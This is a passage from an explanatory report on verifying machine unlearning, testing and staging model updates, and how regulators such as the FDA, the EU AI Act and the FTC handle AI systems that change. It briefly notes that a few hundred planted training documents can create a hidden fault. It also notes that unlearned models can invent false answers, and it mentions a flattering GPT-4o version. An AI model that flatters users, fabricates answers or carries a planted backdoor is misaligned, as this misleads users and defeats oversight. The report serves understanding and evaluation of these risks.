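If the gap is large for the requested data and close to zero for everything else, the provider can show that unlearning affected the right records. Three of the eleven methods they tested, including gradient ascent, did not separate the two groups clearly enough. They added a training stage for those three that widens the gap to 6, which makes each token of a forgotten answer about 400 times less likely on average.

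This gives a user more than a promise. But the gap measures how strongly the new model avoids an answer, and the provider can train for it directly, so it is evidence of suppression. The user also has to trust that the provider compared the two models she says she compared.

### Testing the model that unlearning leaves behind

Even a perfect removal produces a new model, so the developer has to check both that the data's influence is gone and that the model's other behaviour is still acceptable. A model can easily pass one test and fail the other.

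Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, examined nine unlearning methods and found that none left a model reliably honest about what it no longer knew. When they asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its risks to the heart, a model treated with the unlearning method RMU made up a description of the drug. A model treated with another method, NPO, produced meaningless repetitions. Both responses would pass a test of forgetting, but a patient could act on the invented description.

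An answer of "I don't know" can also be misleading. Gu and colleagues added it as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions, and models trained with gradient ascent and similar methods often chose it. When the researchers replaced those words with "I like the weather in California", the models chose that too, so they had learned to prefer a position on the list.

Standard tests of general ability can miss other damage. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, found that unlearning can remove harmless knowledge without much effect on the usual benchmarks. They built a system that generates new test questions to find this lost knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* separately scores the forgotten subject, neighbouring subjects and general knowledge, but it has too few questions on neighbouring subjects to measure slight losses.

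The developer should run both kinds of test on the version that users will receive. Companies often compress a model before release by rounding its weights. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.33 and compression rounds both numbers to 0.3, the repair to that weight disappears. A forum post, *reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, reports that compressing an unlearned model can bring back forgotten answers about TOFU's authors, matching an earlier finding on another benchmark.

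A product may also keep the same data outside the weights, in saved conversations, search indexes or an agent's notes. Xu and colleagues argue that tests on one checkpoint cannot show that the data's influence is gone from the whole system, or that it will stay gone after later updates. They recommend listing every place where the data could survive and treating any unchecked place as unresolved. If a developer removes a customer's letter on Monday and fine-tunes the model on new conversations on Friday, she has to repeat both tests on Friday's version and should also check whether any of the new conversations quote the letter.

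## How do engineers and regulators approve a system that keeps changing?

A developer who cannot prove that a new version behaves like the old one can still show how she made it and what she checked. Engineers and regulators can then approve the process for changing the system as well as the system itself. For example, a hospital might accept scan-reading software that its maker retrains every year if a regulator has agreed in advance what the maker may change and which tests each version must pass.

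### What engineers save and what they rerun

For each version, a careful team saves the weights, the training data, the code and settings, and the instructions and filters around the model. The saved weights let the team restore an earlier version, and the saved data help it find out what went wrong. If a fraud detector starts blocking honest customers on Tuesday, the team can compare Tuesday's training data with Monday's. Without the saved data, the team could still roll back, but it would have to guess at the cause.

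*Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a textbook chapter for engineers on code.europa.eu, describes two ways to update a model. Incremental training continues from the current weights, which is fast but can overwrite old skills. Full retraining takes more computation but avoids biases that build up over many small updates. Many organisations do both, retraining fully every month or year and updating incrementally when something is urgent. Software can also start retraining automatically when monitoring detects a fall in performance. Good records matter even more then, because no person chose the change.

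Developers run each new version through the regression tests that earlier versions passed. A higher average score can hide new errors. Suppose the old version of a medical assistant answers 950 of 1,000 test questions correctly and the new one answers 960. The new version may have corrected 30 of the old version's errors and introduced 20 new ones. If 15 of those 20 concern children's doses, the developer should not release it, even though its score has gone up.

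Rare faults are harder to catch. Suppose an update breaks a behaviour in 1 case in 10,000, and the developer tests 1,000 cases chosen at random. The chance that every one of them passes is:

0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905

The test therefore misses the fault about 90% of the time. She needs about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

She could find the fault much more easily if she knew which topic to test. If all the failures concern children's doses, and one question in 500 is about those, the new version fails on 5% of such questions. Asking 60 of them would expose the fault with a probability of about 95%. But training can change behaviour that seemed unrelated to the new data, so she often won't know which topic to test.

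### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged release, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users and watches what happens before giving it to more. Suppose her service handles a million requests a day and the new version initially handles 1% of them. The table shows how likely the same fault is to occur at least once.

| Requests the new version has handled | Chance of at least one failure |
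|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 (one day at 1%) | 63% |
| 30,000 (three days at 1%) | 95% |
| 1,000,000 (one day at 100%) | Almost 100%, with about 100 failures expected |

Over three days, the staged release causes about 3 failures instead of 300, but someone still has to notice them. A parent who gets a slightly wrong dose may never complain, and users of the flattering version of GPT-4o often liked its answers.

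A problem caused by an update is harder to detect if the old version sometimes makes the same mistake. If the failure rate rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000 requests, each version has to handle about 235,000 requests before the developer has an 80% chance of a statistically clear result. If each version handles 10,000 requests a day, that takes more than three weeks.

Teams can decide before a release which measurements will trigger a rollback, so they don't have to debate it during the launch. This works for changes that arrive as updates. Brecker and colleagues also describe systems that change by accident or by design. If the world changes, or the system learns from each user, there may be no new version to stage. Evaluators would then need something like the trajectory tests that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose.

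### Change plans for medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that helps to diagnose or treat patients. A maker normally has to apply again before significantly changing an authorised device. Since December 2022, however, the law has allowed the maker to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can carry out the planned changes without applying each time.

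The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan for an AI device should contain:

1. **A description of the changes.** The maker lists each one, how often it will happen, whether a person or the software will carry it out, and whether every device will change in the same way.
2. **A protocol for making them.** The maker explains how it will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It has to fix the pass marks in advance.
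3. **An assessment of their impact.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how its tests will control the risks.

The FDA issued the current edition of its guidance in August 2025. It recommends that a plan cover a small number of specific changes that the maker can test, and a plan cannot change what the device is for. If a significant change falls outside the plan, or the new version does not meet its pass marks, the maker will probably have to apply again. A maker who releases the new version anyway risks having the device seized.

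The FDA will also consider plans for software that updates itself, which it calls "continuous learning", and for devices that adapt to particular hospitals or patients. American rules therefore allow devices to keep learning while in use, at least in principle. The agency suggests that makers set boundaries on automatic updates.

Some limits on how a system may change are much easier to test than others. A hospital alarm might adjust a single threshold between 0.6 and 0.8, and its maker can test both ends of that range and several points between them. The maker of a model with billions of weights could limit how far they may move, but would not know how the model behaves everywhere within that limit.

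### A lung-scan reader that changed under its plan

Fibresolve analyses lung CT scans and indicates whether a patient is likely to have idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA first authorised it in 2024. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record shows that the maker, Imvaria, applied in June 2025 to add a change plan and received clearance on November 7.

According to the official summary reproduced in Innolitics' *Fibresolve (with PCCP)*, the plan lets Imvaria train the model on new data, give it extra inputs such as the patient's age, or change its architecture, which can mean using a different network. Each version must be "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a set margin.

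*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested the first update to Fibresolve. The team, which includes Imvaria staff, added a second network that also uses age, sex and a measure of lung capacity. When the lung measurement is missing, Fibresolve uses version 1. The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom were in the training data.

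| Result | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without the disease whom it correctly ruled out | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The protocol set the margin at ten percentage points. For the first row, the difference was +3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to +9.1. Version 2 passed because the bottom of that range is well above −10. But the range includes zero, so the test does not show that version 2 is better.

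The two versions gave different answers for ten patients. Judging from the totals, version 2 was right about eight of them and wrong about the other two, whom version 1 had classified correctly.

The margin is also wide. A version that found three fewer patients than version 1, instead of three more, would probably have passed. The official summary describes a comparison with the "prior version", so several small losses in a row could add up. The pass marks from the original study limit the total loss, but one only requires the device to identify more than 30% of patients with the disease.

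### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest product rules to high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or medical diagnosis. The provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before putting such a system on the market.

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a system undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. Recital 128 adds that the initial assessment must have covered those changes.

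The Act therefore permits learning in use if the provider plans for it, but it is unclear how detailed the plan has to be. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* lists this among several open questions. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a tool that ranks job applicants. A company retrains it regularly on the last twelve months of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. The exemption would probably apply if the provider had planned the retraining and set limits on such shifts. Otherwise, the company might need a new assessment.

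Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can. A plan containing only the statement "we may retrain on new data" would cover almost any change, and a regulator should be reluctant to accept it.

European product rules also let a maker skip tests on aspects of a product that a modification does not affect. This works for ordinary software when a programmer changes one feature and leaves the login page alone, but it is much harder to apply to a model whose weights have all changed. CERRE includes unlearning among the changes that may alter a system's risks, so a provider who removes somebody's data to comply with privacy law might then need a new assessment under the AI Act.

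CERRE also describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms. The first system's provider releases a planned update that makes the estimates more accurate. The second system now receives estimates unlike those its developers tested it on, so its alarms may get worse although nobody has changed it. Neither provider has necessarily made a substantial modification.

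Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. Suppose the hiring tool learns from how well new employees perform. It gets no performance data on good applicants it ranked too low, because the company did not hire them. The company could interview a few low-ranked applicants chosen at random to give the tool some evidence of its mistakes.

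Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A staged release that gives an unfinished version to 1% of users could therefore trigger the duties that the developer is still preparing to meet. High-risk systems have a separate legal route for real-world testing, but CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models.

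Nobody has yet had to apply the high-risk rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems classified by their use, such as hiring tools, and to August 2, 2028 for those covered by product laws, such as medical devices.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules and do not undergo an initial conformity assessment that a new version could be compared with. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has studied how to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Regulators could compare the abilities or individual answers of the original and modified models, or use indirect measures of the modification process, such as the amount of computation. Computation would be easy to check but a poor guide to behaviour, since a few hundred documents planted in the training data can be enough to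 create a hidden fault.

### Frozen models in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has taken a stricter approach. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that finish learning during development and stay frozen in operation. A manufacturer can still improve a model, but must do so on the ground and get the new version approved as a design change.

This means that test results from the sample still apply to the product. If a landing aid fails on one aircraft, investigators can examine the same weights on every other aircraft that uses that version. If each aircraft had learned from its own flights, they would have to examine each one separately, and might learn little about the rest from a fault found in one.

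The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to aircraft. EU lawmakers must instead take them into account when writing aviation rules, so an aircraft manufacturer cannot rely on the Act's exemption for planned learning.

### Reports on modified frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that releases such a model, or a "substantially modified" version, must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

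The state does not approve the model, so the law does not require the model to stay frozen, nor does it certify a model that changes. Large developers also decide for themselves what counts as a substantial modification, but they must explain their method in a published safety framework. A developer that compared each version only with the previous one could make hundreds of small changes without ever reporting a substantial one.

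Computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts toward the threshold, so a model that keeps learning could cross it after release. But many leading models, including most of the Claude models released in 2026, may stay below it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. After amendments in 2026, it follows California's law closely, including on modified models.

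### Orders to delete the whole model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has dealt with bad training data by ordering companies to destroy the models built on it. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, used faces from users' photos to develop its face-recognition technology. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric data from Ever's users.

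In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar order over Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. The government alleged that the company had collected children's data without proper parental consent. WW and its subsidiary paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data, along with any models or algorithms built with them.

These orders avoid the difficulties of selective removal because nobody has to calculate how much a child's records affected the weights, or judge whether unlearning has removed that effect. An inspector still has to find every copy of the model, but that is a more familiar task.

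Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, welcomed the Everalbum order because earlier settlements had let companies keep algorithms built on improperly obtained data. Deletion takes away that benefit and gives other companies a reason to check their data before training. But the penalty may bear little relation to the harm, because a company that improperly used one record in a million would lose as much as one that had stolen all its data.

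The company can usually train a new model on data it is entitled to use, which amounts to retraining from scratch. A developer that had used SISA or separate experts could propose deleting only the affected parts, but the phrase "in whole or in part" would still cover a combined system unless the regulator agreed to treat its parts separately.

### Too strict or too loose

Makers of medical AI often complain that the rules push them towards frozen models, which never change after release, even where the law permits learning. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that the cost of new assessments often leads manufacturers to sell frozen models. One of the team works for Philips, which makes medical devices, but the concern is reasonable because a frozen model can lose accuracy as patients and equipment change.

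In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding change plans to EU medical device law. Freyer and colleagues support this but doubt that it will be enough, because a plan covers only changes that the maker can anticipate. Such a plan does not suit a diagnostic model that learns continuously from new cases. They add that in the United States, the freedom a plan gives depends on what the regulator will accept.

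*Predetermined Change Control Plans* is more optimistic. It argues that a single approval before release does not suit models that change, and that if regulators approve changes in advance, makers can improve their models with real-world data without applying again each time.

Critics on the other side worry that regulators will promise too much when they approve a changing system. Brecker and colleagues conclude that such systems need continuous reassessment, which assessors can provide only to a limited extent. A maker can also plan a change without anticipating its effects. For example, a plan to retrain every year on new scans is clear, but it does not list the behaviours that the new scans will alter.

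This matters more for systems that can do more things. Fibresolve gives one of two answers about one disease, so testing it on a few hundred well-chosen patients can cover most of what doctors rely on it for. A chatbot's maker could write an equally careful plan for yearly retraining, with pass marks for medicine, coding and honesty, and the new version could meet all of them but still have a habit the plan didn't test for, such as talking about goblins.
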